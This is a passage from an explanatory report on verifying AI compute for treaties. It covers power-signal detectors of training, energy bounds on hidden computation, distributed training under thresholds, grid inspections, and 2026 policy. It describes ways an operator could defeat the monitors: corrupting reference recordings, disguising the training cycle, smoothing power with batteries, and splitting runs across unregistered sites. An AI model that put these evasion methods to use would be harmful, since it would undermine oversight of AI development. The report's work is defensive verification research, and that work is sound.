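The fourth row follows from how Kimpson sets the threshold. The original set had 340 windows, and the threshold was the score that 5 per cent of them exceeded. Adding 18 windows of training brought the set to 358. Since 5 per cent of 358 is about 18, the training windows alone could fill the top 5 per cent, and the threshold rose into the range of their scores. The monitor can also miss training if the recordings that the forest learns from include some. When training made up 7 per cent of those recordings, the monitor no longer flagged any of a separate run of the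 same kind of training.

A verifier can test a monitor by asking the operator to run some training that both sides know about. A single test of this kind would have exposed the problem with the monitor in the third row, which flagged only 0.17 per cent of the known training, whereas a healthy monitor flagged all of it.

The same test does not reveal the problem with the monitor in the fourth row, which still flagged more than 99.6 per cent of the known training. Ordinary training running alone on a GPU looks very different from declared work, so it stays above even a raised threshold. The hidden training looked more like declared work and fell below it. Passing the test is therefore evidence only that the monitor can detect training about as conspicuous as the example. Kimpson recommends testing with examples that resemble the declared work as closely as the hidden training would. This removes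 part of the method's advantage, because the verifier then needs realistic examples of disguised training to test the monitor, even if it doesn't need them to build it.

It would be better to prevent corruption by making sure that the GPU runs only permitted work while the inspectors record it. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may struggle to confirm that the code they are reading is the code that is running. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could instead record the declared work on its own similar hardware. This would keep the operator away from the recording, but the signals would have to match across machines, and the verifier's copies of the chips could contain hidden flaws.

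An honest reference also has to cover normal variation. With a reference from about four minutes of decode, the check flagged 29 per cent of decode from other days, compared with 11 per cent of the rest of the same recording. With the full reference, which included decode from three different days, it flagged only 0.6 per cent of decode on the test day. Even then, the least conspicuous hidden training scored 0.66, only slightly above the threshold of about 0.63 that separates normal from unusual. Re-estimating the threshold from resampled recordings moved it as high as 0.64.

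### Detecting training from a facility's total power

The facility study that Kimpson, Baker and Graham published in October 2026 looks for synchronised training in the total power, without needing a probe on any chip. Such training adds a cycle to the power that repeats about once a second. The cycle's frequency drifts because every step has to wait for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or the network is busy. A test for one fixed frequency therefore loses track of the cycle.

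The researchers adapted a method from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves. The software takes five minutes of readings and divides them into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame it calculates how strong the variation is at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then searches for the path through the frames that stays on the strongest frequencies without jumping about. The score of a path is:

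V = (sum of contrasts − sum of jumps) ÷ number of frames

The contrast is the natural logarithm of the strength at the chosen frequency divided by the typical strength in that frame. A jump is the number of frequency steps between one frame and the next. A cycle 7.4 times as strong as the background has a contrast of 2. If it moves one step every second frame, an average of half a step per frame, its score is about 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. An example of inference scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91, because its random fluctuations never formed a strong path for long.

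When the operator did not try to hide training, the method detected 96 to 100 per cent of five-minute training recordings, depending on how far the frequency drifted. It wrongly flagged 1 per cent of recordings in which inference was the main work. The better of two fixed-frequency tests detected 98 per cent of training recordings without drift, but only 23 per cent with moderate drift.

A basic meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent. A billing meter that records the total every half hour would be useless, since each total would cover about 1,800 cycles.

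Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding the cycle, across 46 settings. At 43 of them, the method still flagged at least 95 per cent of the five-minute recordings. The strongest disguise they found hid 73 per cent of recordings. A verifier would watch for much longer than five minutes, so they also simulated 200 days of training with that disguise and combined the evidence from each day's 288 recordings. This caught 87 per cent of the runs within a day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent per day. Raising an alarm for every flagged recording would have caused about three false alarms a day at an honest facility.

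Watching for a second day might not catch many of the remaining runs. For 25 of the 200 runs, the evidence did not build up on average, so this test would probably not catch them however long it continued.

In an experiment with a model of 30 million weights, training with the disguise took 93 per cent more computation to reach the same loss. At that rate, a developer who needed 10^25 FLOP without the disguise would need about 1.9 × 10^25 with it. A related disguise took 267 per cent more, and within six hours the method caught every run that used this second disguise. The researchers reduced the 93 per cent to 81 by adjusting the training settings. Someone with more time and a larger budget might reduce it further, and nobody has measured the extra computation for a large model.

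All the power recordings in this study were simulated. The training simulation uses published measurements, including a fall in power of about 30 per cent while chips communicate. Kimpson and colleagues had to devise the inference simulation themselves, and they haven't compared it with measurements from a real service. The 1 per cent false-alarm rate depends on the inference simulation, so somebody would need to repeat the test in a working data centre to find out whether the rate holds there.

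Some honest work might also produce a regular cycle, such as servers that only read prompts or a company running a large batch of tests. The power controller on an A100 added its own slow cycle whenever the load varied. A verifier could list such causes for each building, but would need access to it. Scher and Thiergart also point out that measurements of a whole data centre don't work if it does other power-hungry computing, and recommend keeping AI chips in separate buildings.

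Batteries are a more serious problem. Operators have good reason to smooth the power that training draws, because rapid swings can disturb the grid. Enough storage between the chips and the meter could remove the cycle from the meter's readings altogether. The verifier could move the meter to the chips' side of the batteries, or add one to the batteries, which would have to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the batteries were inside the racks, the verifier would need sensors there too.

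### What the sensors could reveal

A sensor good enough to recognise training may also pick up information the operator has a right to keep secret. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals to recover the designs and weights of neural networks, and others that reconstructed users' text.

The attacks on text exploit mixture-of-experts models, in which each token determines which groups of weights, called experts, process it. *Gabriel Kulp*, a MATS page about Kulp's projects at the research training programme, describes how an observer could use radio signals, sound or changes in power to work out which experts were active, and then guess the words.

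The operator also has to trust the sensor. Baker and colleagues warn that a monitoring device could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. They suggest that all parties use the same simple, open design, and that the operator take apart a random sample. The sensors would have no internet connection. Inspectors would read the logs on site with the operator's staff present, as nuclear inspectors do.

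Other defences try to limit how much can leak from a rack. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from MIRI, a nonprofit institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, concludes that manufacturing costs wouldn't prevent engineers from limiting hidden channels to around kilobits a second. That limit would protect a model's weights far better than it would protect conversations. At one kilobit a second, copying a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each would take about 35 years, but the same channel could carry nearly 60 tokens of text a second, because a token needs at most about 17 bits. Such shielding would presumably also weaken the signals outside the rack, so the verifier might have to put its sensors inside.

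Taking fewer readings should reduce the risk. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector lost little accuracy when they discarded more than 99 per cent of the readings, and a facility meter needs only two readings a second, each covering thousands of chips combined. An agreement could require sensors that are physically unable to record more than the detector needs. None of the three detection studies measured how much of a model's design or its users' text someone could recover from the reduced signal, which a developer would want to know before accepting even these sensors.

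## How much undeclared computation a power reading cannot rule out

Recognising training may be enough to enforce a ban on it, but some agreements would instead limit the total amount of computation. To check such a limit with a power meter, a verifier has to convert energy into operations. Even if the meter is perfect and the operator did all the work it declared, the GPU could also have done hidden work without using a suspicious amount of energy.

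*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson et al., October 2026) calculates that, in the worst case, the energy total from an NVIDIA A100 can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's capacity over the same period. The figure can exceed 1 because the paper measures capacity in the declared number format, and hidden work could use a format in which the chip runs faster.

Unlike the uncertainty budget for training computation, this uncertainty analysis can't treat errors as independent, because an operator who wanted to hide computation could push them all in the same direction. Kimpson and colleagues therefore set every unknown to the value that would allow the most hidden computation.

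### Why one energy total fits many workloads

The energy E that a chip uses is roughly:

E = r × C + E₀

Here C is the number of operations, r is the energy per operation, and E₀ is the overhead, the energy the chip uses even when it isn't computing. A verifier could calculate C directly if r and E₀ were fixed, but r depends on the work. Much of the energy goes into switching transistors, and how many switch depends on the length and values of the numbers being processed and how far the data has to travel. Each switch also takes more energy at a higher voltage, which usually rises with the chip's clock speed.

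Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy used by the same matrix multiplication in 60 combinations of number format, values and data storage. Energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a factor of about 25.

| Cause of variation | Typical ratio of highest to lowest energy per operation |
|---|---|
| Number format, from 8-bit to 32-bit | 13.5 |
| Values in the matrices | 1.88 |
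| Voltage | About 1.5 (an estimate, not a measurement) |
| Where the chip stores the data | 1.04 |

The last ratio is small because matrix multiplication reuses its data many times. It would probably be larger for work that spends most of its time fetching data.

Power varies with the values being processed, even when the number of operations is the same. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, also found that power on an A100 varied by up to 67 per cent with the values in the matrices. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a paper on software for training language models, reports that this was the difference between random and fixed values, and that computation with random values ran about 4 per cent slower. Each operation on random values therefore used about 74 per cent more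 energy. The 2026 paper also cites Gregersen and colleagues (2024), who found differences of nearly 40 per cent.

### The energy limit and the capacity limit

Suppose that the declared work fills a share h of the chip's capacity and costs somewhere between r_low and r_high per operation. An honest operator's work might cost r_high, so the verifier has to accept an energy total that high. If the work really cost only r_low, the rest of the energy could have gone into hidden work. Uncertainty about the overhead leaves some more energy unexplained. Dividing all this energy by r_hidden, the least that a hidden operation could cost, gives the energy limit:

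energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + b

The term b is the uncertainty in the overhead, converted into hidden operations and expressed as a share of capacity.

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. The declared work leaves a share 1 − h of the capacity free, and the hidden work may run γ times as fast as the declared work:

capacity limit = (1 − h) × γ

Hidden work needs both energy and time, so the smaller limit applies.

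In an invented example, the declared work uses half the chip's capacity and between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy per operation. A hidden operation uses at least 0.4 units, the uncertainty in the overhead is equivalent to 0.1 of capacity, and hidden work can run at twice the declared rate.

energy limit = 0.5 × (1.2 − 0.8) ÷ 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.6

capacity limit = (1 − 0.5) × 2 = 1.0

The verifier can't exclude hidden work equal to 0.6 of capacity, which is more than the declared work itself. If it could narrow the declared cost to between 0.95 and 1.05 units, the energy limit would be much lower:

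energy limit = 0.5 × (1.05 − 0.95) ÷ 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.225

Nearly half of what remains comes from the overhead, so further work on the declared cost would help less and less.

As h rises, the energy limit rises and the capacity limit falls. With the original range of costs, the two limits meet when the declared work fills 63 per cent of capacity, and at that point the verifier can't rule out hidden work equal to 0.73 of capacity. The operator decides how much work to declare, so a verifier that wants a guarantee has to assume this worst case.

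### Results for the A100

The figure of 1.16 depends on the verifier being able to confirm that the declared work used 16-bit numbers. That confirmation narrows the possible energy use of the declared work to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. The hidden operations that need the least energy use 8-bit numbers and take about 0.51 picojoules each, and the A100's published peak rate for them is twice its 16-bit rate.

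The overhead was between 60 and 101 watts, depending on what the chip had just been running and allowing for sensor error. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, the 41-watt difference would power about 81 trillion operations a second, or 26 per cent of the chip's 16-bit peak.

With these figures, the bound on undeclared computation is highest when the declared work fills 42 per cent of capacity, which is an ordinary arithmetic utilisation for honest training. The bound falls to about 0.26 for a chip that the operator declares idle, and to zero for one that the declared work fills completely. The formula counts the remaining capacity as available for undeclared work, although a real training job at 42 per cent may spend much of the other 58 per cent waiting for data.

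For a sense of scale, the 16-bit capacity of 10,000 A100s over a 30-day month is:

10,000 × 2.59 × 10^6 s × 3.12 × 10^14 per second ≈ 8.1 × 10^24 operations

If the worst case applied to every chip, the hidden work could reach 9.4 × 10^24 operations. That is close to the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although the hidden work is counted in 8-bit integer operations, which aren't strictly floating-point operations. The estimate is rough because Kimpson and colleagues haven't worked out a bound for many chips that share power and cooling.

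The true worst case for one chip may be below 1.16, since perhaps no real workload can reach every extreme at once. To see how much hidden work was possible in practice, the researchers compared pairs of runs on an A100. Both runs in a pair did the same declared work, but one also did hidden work, and their energy use was close enough that the verifier would have accepted either. The most they hid this way was 0.41 of capacity.

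This proves that the problem is real, but it doesn't show that an operator could hide that much useful work. The hidden operations used about 0.54 picojoules each, close to the energy needed to multiply zeros, which achieves nothing. Operations in a layer of a real language model use at least 2.53 picojoules each, so the same energy would have powered at most about a fifth as many.

The figure of 1.16 also depends on how fast the chip runs. It would be 0.91 at the speeds the researchers' own programs reached, rather than the published peaks. But 1.16 could also be too low. The researchers couldn't set the clock speed, as an operator could, so their measurements leave out most of the effect of voltage. For example, if that effect widened the declared energy range to between 1.10 and 3.3 picojoules, the formula would give about 1.45.

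### What would lower the bound

Kimpson and colleagues calculated how far the bound falls as the verifier learns or assumes more. Each row of the table keeps the conditions in the rows above it. The last column applies the bound to 10,000 A100s over 30 days, with the same caveat as before.

| Added information or assumption | Largest hidden work, as a share of capacity | Hidden operations in the cluster |
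|---|---|---|
| The declared work used 16-bit numbers | 1.16 | 9.4 × 10^24 |
| The verifier re-runs the declared work and knows the operator's clock speed | 0.34 | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as the language-model layers in the tests | 0.071 | 5.7 × 10^23 |
| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead wasn't that of a cold chip | 0.059 | 4.8 × 10^23 |

Re-running the declared work helps because the verifier can measure how much energy it uses instead of allowing for the whole possible range. The measurement must then be applied to the operator's chip, which may differ from the verifier's. Measurements on different A100s agreed to within 2 to 3 per cent, and the figure of 0.34 assumes a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation. With a difference of 0.2 picojoules, the researchers' example for chips from different makers, the bound would be about 0.54. Even if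 the two chips matched perfectly, it would be about 0.26 because of the overhead.

Re-running also lowers the bound very little unless the verifier knows the operator's clock speed. Without it, the bound stays at about 1, because the same work could have used up to 1.5 times as much energy at another speed and voltage. Kimpson and colleagues know of no way for a verifier to observe the clock reliably today, so even a bound of 0.34 isn't yet achievable.

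The last two rows depend on assumptions about the operator. The energy figure of 2.53 picojoules comes from two versions of a layer from Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, running in 8-bit form on real text. The researchers acknowledge that it isn't a minimum for all useful computation. An operator whose method used less energy could do more hidden work than the table allows. A government negotiating a treaty would be unwise to rely on the 0.059 figure unless it had independent grounds for treating 2.53 picojoules as a minimum.

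A simpler assumption is that hidden work uses 16-bit numbers. This would lower the bound from 1.16 to 0.66, or from 0.34 to 0.23 if the verifier also re-ran the declared work. Kimpson and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for secretly training a frontier model. The assumption is less safe for hidden inference, which often uses 8-bit numbers.

### What telemetry could supply

The basic calculation needs only a total in joules, which OpenTelemetry's hardware conventions cover. Information about clock speed, number format and memory traffic lowers the bound, but OpenTelemetry's GPU conventions have no fields for it.

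NVIDIA's own tools report more than power. NVML gives the clock speed, and NVIDIA's *Profiling* describes low-overhead counters in DCGM that measure the activity of the chip's memory, its matrix units, and its separate arithmetic units for 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. These counters could reveal that a chip was using a number format the operator hadn't declared.

But the counter for the matrix units combines floating-point and integer work, so it wouldn't separate declared 16-bit operations from hidden 8-bit ones. It also measures only the share of clock cycles in which the units are active, so a verifier would need the clock speed to calculate operations per second. In NVIDIA's example, an A100's matrix units are active in about 93 per cent of cycles while the chip does about 253 trillion operations a second, 81 per cent of its published peak.

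A verifier with a trusted counter could compare the recorded activity directly with the declared work and might hardly need the energy total. But the counter's readings would need the same protection against forgery as those from any other GPU counter.

Kimpson and colleagues suggest three ways to establish the clock speed. The chip could sign its own clock readings, the data centre could lock the clocks at an agreed speed, or an antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. Each kind of chip pairs clock speed and voltage in a known way, so the clock speed would also give the voltage. The overhead accounts for about 70 per cent of the final bound, and a trusted direct measurement of it would lower the bound from 0.059 to 0.030.

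### Recognising the type of work

A verifier can be good at recognising training from a GPU's power but poor at estimating how much computation took place, because the detectors rely on moment-to-moment changes in power, while the bound uses only the total energy. Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, for example, leave out any steady current, so they would be almost useless for estimating energy.

More frequent readings don't necessarily tighten the bound either. In Kimpson and colleagues' model, the energy per operation and the overhead can change at any moment within their ranges, so a verifier learns no more about the amount of computation from a detailed power recording than from the total energy. These quantities can't change so freely on real chips. The researchers expect that a verifier could get a tighter bound by modelling how quickly power can rise and fall, but they haven't calculated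 how much tighter.

If an agreement bans all training on a cluster, the figure of 1.16 probably overstates the risk, because it covers hidden work of any kind and hidden training would also have to get past a detector. But if the agreement allows small training runs, a detector's alarm may only confirm a run the operator has already declared. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge in their study of facility power that their method would also pick up permitted fine-tuning. To find out how large a run was, the verifier would have to go back to the total energy.

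## Who would collect the measurements and what they would miss

Researchers have tested most methods of checking AI computation on a single GPU, on a single machine or in simulations. To find out how well these methods work on real clusters, researchers need readings from large jobs of known types. Under the open telemetry proposal, a new public body called the Open Compute Verification Observatory would gather these readings.

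### The proposed observatory

The author argues that only publicly funded projects could supply the data now. Leading AI companies run large enough jobs but probably wouldn't tell outsiders what each job was. Independent researchers would label their jobs but can't afford large clusters.

The observatory would start in Switzerland, where the Swiss AI Initiative is developing Apertus, a language model with public weights and training data. The initiative uses Alps, a cluster with more than 10,000 NVIDIA GH200 GPUs. The operators would publish all the GPU counters and label each job by type, such as training, inference or non-AI work. Because the training data is public, outsiders could also count the tokens themselves when they estimate FLOP.

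Public clusters in other countries could then join. Over time, the observatory would add network taps, external power and electromagnetic sensors, attestation and cryptographic proofs, and researchers could compare these methods on the same jobs. The author envisions something like the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, which maintains the international system of units, and hopes the United States and China would accept Switzerland as neutral ground.

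### The Galmon precedent

The author's main precedent comes from satellite navigation. In July 2019 Galileo, the EU's navigation system, went down for about a week, and official channels gave almost no information about the outage. Within about two months, Bert Hubert and a group of volunteers had built Galmon without needing a treaty or anyone's permission. Galmon is a network of receivers that works out the satellites' clocks and orbits and publicly flags sudden jumps.

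This was possible because Galileo has to broadcast its signals to be of any use, and because the EU publishes a document explaining their format. Publishing a format for GPU readings would be fairly easy, and OpenTelemetry's hardware conventions are a start. But GPU readings stay inside the data centre unless the operator sends them out, and some operators may not even record them.

Nobody was trying to fool Galmon's volunteers either. Galileo's operators would have misled their own users by broadcasting false signals, whereas an AI developer could send false GPU readings to an observatory without affecting its customers. Galmon is good evidence that a small group can build a measurement network quickly once the data is available, but it doesn't show much about how to get data from an unwilling operator.

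### Objections to voluntary reporting

The author expects critics to object that the volunteers would be the organisations nobody is worried about. The author replies that the observatory is meant to build a public record of what real clusters look like and show that institutions in different countries can work together, not to catch cheats. This seems a fair answer, because researchers need examples from honest organisations to measure false alarms.

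More seriously, a company could take part to avoid real verification. It could publish harmless readings from one cluster as proof of openness, and governments might decide that the voluntary scheme was enough. The author concedes that a treaty would need much more but doesn't propose a safeguard. One possible safeguard is to publish the share of each operator's chips that the readings cover. A company that reported on 2,000 of its 200,000 chips would then be listed at 1 per cent.

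Evaders could also use public recordings to practise disguising training as ordinary work. The observatory could keep some recordings private for testing detectors, but this would make it less open.

### What shared readings could settle

Long recordings from Alps could show whether a classifier's false alarms last for seconds or for as long as a job runs. They could also show what training looks like on thousands of GPUs, with pauses for checkpoints and failures, whereas Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs at once.

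The number of different jobs would matter more than the number of GPUs, because all the GPUs in a job do much the same work. A job that ran on 5,000 GPUs would still count as one job. As with random checks of training segments, 300 randomly chosen honest jobs without a lasting false alarm would be reasonable evidence that the true rate of such alarms is below 1 per cent.

Measurements from a research cluster such as Alps wouldn't cover every kind of customer. Alps probably doesn't run a chatbot for millions of people, the use for which the false-alarm rate matters most, and its GH200 chips may behave differently from the chips that Google and Amazon design. Staff could stage disguised training runs, but they might not think of the disguises that a determined government would use.

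### Developers' reasons to refuse

Commercial developers have reasons to keep even simple readings private. Power and memory use across a cluster would show competitors how many chips a company has, how busy they are and roughly when a big training run starts. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a "transparency-security tradeoff", in which facts as basic as location or computing capacity can give away strategic information. A monitoring program on every machine would also be an attractive target for hackers.

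Privacy is a bigger problem for logs of deployed systems, which may contain customers' conversations, than for GPU counters.

Companies may also worry about liability. California's SB 53 prohibits developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, with penalties of up to $1 million. Detailed records could help an honest developer defend itself, but they could also give a regulator or litigant proof that an earlier statement was wrong. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise keeping only the records the law requires.

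Baker and colleagues add that verification could hinder innovation and concentrate information and power in the hands of whoever runs it. They suggest limiting verification to large-scale computation and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

A developer could share less in at least three ways:

| Arrangement | What outsiders receive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Processing on site | The output of an approved program, such as a label for each job | The verifier can't apply a better classifier later |
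| Reporting only results | A total, or a pass or fail | Mistakes are hard to find |
| Access for an auditor | The auditor's opinion | Everyone has to trust the auditor |

An operator could reduce the first two weaknesses by storing the original readings and giving hashes of them to an outside party. Inspectors could then examine the readings for any disputed hours on site and use the hashes to confirm that nobody had changed them since the hashes were handed over.

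Confidential computing already allows a version of this for safety tests. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a developer can supply a private model, an evaluator can supply private questions, and both can review the code that runs the test. Each side learns only the final result. The board warns that this probably wouldn't stay secure against every government. It suggests that the most sensitive work use neutral data centres that rival parties build and guard together.

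An auditor is the simplest choice within one country, where companies already show their accounts to outside firms. Rival governments may not find an auditor they both trust, so the board sees an advantage in hardware that can verify claims by itself. But expert estimates for developing such hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

In another scheme the board describes, a developer would notify a government or international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud company would check the notification before providing the chips. The board acknowledges that developers could rent chips in another country instead. The check also wouldn't cover developers that own their chips.

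### Training split across small sites

A verifier could have perfect readings from every declared cluster and still miss a secret one. Baker and colleagues therefore treat finding hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips as a separate task from accounting for the known ones. They expect whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and staff interviews to help with both tasks.

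A developer could also split one training run among several cloud companies so that each sees only a job below the reporting threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to "structuring", in which money launderers divide a large sum into deposits too small for a bank to report.

Splitting a run across sites used to be impractical because the chips have to exchange gradients after every step. A family of methods called DiLoCo avoids most of this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, and the sites then average their changes. If they average every 19 steps and compress the data 150-fold, they send far less data than they would in ordinary training.

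*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates how much hardware a developer would need to pass various thresholds this way. The study starts from the agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025, which would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips. Rahman assumes that no site exceeds the registration limit, that the sites have ordinary 100-megabit internet connections, and that the run can last about two years.

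| Threshold (FLOP) | Unregistered sites | Hardware cost | Computation for an equally good model in one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (proposed agreement) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 (EU AI Act) | 34 | $30.7 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 (California's SB 53) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The first row is easy to check. The two sites have 32 H100s in all, each with a peak speed of about 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic. If they reach 40 per cent of that speed for 740 days (6.39 × 10^7 seconds), and splitting the run wastes a fifth of the work, the total is:

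32 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 6.39 × 10^7 × 0.80 ≈ 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The last column matters because small sites don't have enough memory for a large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one for longer than is efficient. In the third row, a developer who spent $3.8 billion would exceed California's threshold but get a model that one large cluster could match with about a fifth of the computation.

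The first row is also the most reliable. The largest real run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a little over a third of the computation in that row. Much of the rest is extrapolated from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. Rahman is confident that developers could cross the thresholds but much less sure of the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP.

The two-year limit assumes that an agreement has slowed AI progress. The longest run worth starting depends on how fast hardware, software and spending improve, because a later run with better technology can overtake one that takes too long. With yearly growth of 6, 50 and 3 per cent, the limit is:

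T = 1 ÷ (ln 1.06 + ln 1.50 + ln 1.03) ≈ 2 years

At today's growth rates it is about four and a half months. A developer that wanted to evade the EU threshold now would therefore need more than five times the hardware listed in the table. Rahman writes that the set-ups would pass the thresholds by wide margins even in six months, but this doesn't fit the table's second row, where 34 sites only just reach 10^25 FLOP in two years.

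Limiting internet speeds or monitoring internet traffic probably wouldn't stop this kind of training. The sites can manage with less than 40 megabits a second, which is below the average US home upload speed, and can encrypt and disguise their traffic. Rahman has more hope for whistleblowers, chip registries and limits on how much memory an unregistered site may have.

A memory limit may not help much by itself. The draft agreement from MIRI, where Rahman works, sets the limit at 1,280 gigabytes. The 34 sites in the second row use chips with more memory and would have to register, but 16 H100s have exactly 1,280 gigabytes. By Rahman's figures, 16 sites with H100s and one-gigabit connections could reach 10^25 FLOP for only $12.9 million.

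A registry would be more useful if a regulator could verify where the chips were. In one proposal, a server at a known location sends a chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 2 milliseconds would mean the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. If thousands of registered chips stopped replying, the regulator would know that something was wrong. This method would still miss chips that smugglers or secret factories had kept off the registry.

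### Looking for hidden sites on the power grid

In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) calculated whether US electricity companies could find hidden sites as small as 16 H100s from the electricity they use. Each chip and its share of the server draw about a kilowatt. Cooling adds around 60 per cent, so the whole site draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 homes.

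A hidden training site with its own electricity meter should be fairly easy to find. It would stand out on a residential meter, and only about 943,000 of the 5.9 million US commercial buildings average more than 25 kilowatts. Most businesses use much less power at night, while a training site runs around the clock. Among 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only 6 had such a steady load. If the same share held for all 943,000 buildings, inspectors would need to visit about 7,100 buildings without a hidden site, which seems manageable.

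Electricity companies have already done something similar. In the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 sites at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts. BC Hydro, the province's electricity company, compared the power entering parts of its network with the total on customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by over 80 per cent. This is better evidence than a simulation, but the method detected stolen power, and a careful AI developer would pay for its electricity.

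Such a developer could also hide its chips behind the meter of a larger business. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the hidden chips, which leaves about 235,000 possible hosts for a 16-chip site. Inspectors would have to visit a random sample of them. If they visit a share s of the hosts and the run uses k sites, the chance of finding at least one site is about 1 − (1 − s)^k, much as it is for checks of training segments.

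A larger run is easier to detect because it needs more sites. The table shows how many inspections are needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one site within two years.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Hidden 16-chip sites | Inspections a year | Worst case for inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 13 | 24,112 | 39,966 |
| 10^26 | 131 | 2,649 | 6,748 |
| 10^27 | 1,313 | 267 | 804 |

For comparison, the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

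The figures don't cover training runs of 10^24 FLOP, the size at which the proposed agreement would ban them. Rahman estimates that a run of that size would use two sites. By the same formula, inspectors would have to visit about 78 per cent of the hosts, or 182,000 buildings, within two years. That is about 91,000 inspections a year, three times as many as OSHA carries out. Random inspections could therefore support a limit of 10^26 FLOP much more easily than the agreement's stricter limit.

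These figures also assume that inspectors always recognise hidden chips when they visit. The study leaves out off-grid sites and relies on honest data from electricity companies. A regulator in a democratic country could probably get this data, subject to privacy law, but a government hiding its own training run could falsify its grid data.

Staff may be a better source of information than meters. Parshall estimates that each 16-chip site needs about one hands-on repair a year, so a run with 131 sites would keep one or two technicians busy. Electricians, internet providers and the hosts' own employees might also notice the equipment, and any of them could talk to an inspector.

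### What could compel or reward reporting

Current laws require developers to report facts about their models, but not raw telemetry. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the largest models to notify the European Commission, which accepts an estimate of training computation with documented assumptions. The threat of a fine gives developers a reason to keep records that support the estimate, but they can choose which records to keep.

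A US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It also required them to disclose their cybersecurity and risk management practices. These requirements ended in January 2025.

In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for security risks for up to a month before release, but Newsday (2026) reports that developers don't have to take part. PPC Land (2026) reports that an earlier draft had a 90-day review period, and cites a consultant who attributes the delay in signing to industry objections.

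Six companies signed the White House's AI accord on 29 September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. The plan centres on independent audits and stronger internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In October, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the president's AI task force had also told AI companies to report incidents.

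The accord had no dates until 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now agreed to do:

| What each company will do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to check that its models are safe | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
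| Put minimum standards for those controls into effect | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to review how well it has complied | 31 January 2027 |

The White House said in a statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the controls should ensure models don't access "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor testing this would need traces of what AI agents did, including the tools they used and any gaps in the records, and would find GPU counters of little use.

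The commitments don't settle whether auditors will get those traces or, as Stan points out, when the auditors have to finish. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor to read its policy documents. Publishing what each auditor was allowed to see would be more informative.

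Chip vendors may currently have more practical influence over telemetry than governments do. NVIDIA offers its Fleet Intelligence service free to owners of its Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems, according to Converge Digest. The service helps operators find overheating chips and wasted power, so they have a reason to use it even if they don't care about AI governance. TechSpot reports that it also shows them where their GPUs are. NVIDIA has published the code of the program that collects the readings, so outsiders can check what it is designed to send.

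NVIDIA has decided to require the service for some cloud companies abroad, which suggests that a vendor can make reporting a condition of doing business without a new law. But the readings go to NVIDIA, which has no general duty to share them with an observatory or a regulator. NVIDIA also sells chips to the companies it would monitor and has itself signed the accord. The Chinese government probably wouldn't accept an American company as the verifier for its data centres, and many of those use Chinese chips anyway.

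Governments could also buy AI services only from developers that keep certain telemetry and let an auditor examine it. *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) points to the precedent of the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components. An executive order and later purchasing rules made these lists a practical requirement for companies that sell software to the US government. The prospect of a large contract might persuade a company that would never volunteer, but this policy wouldn't affect a developer with no interest in government business.
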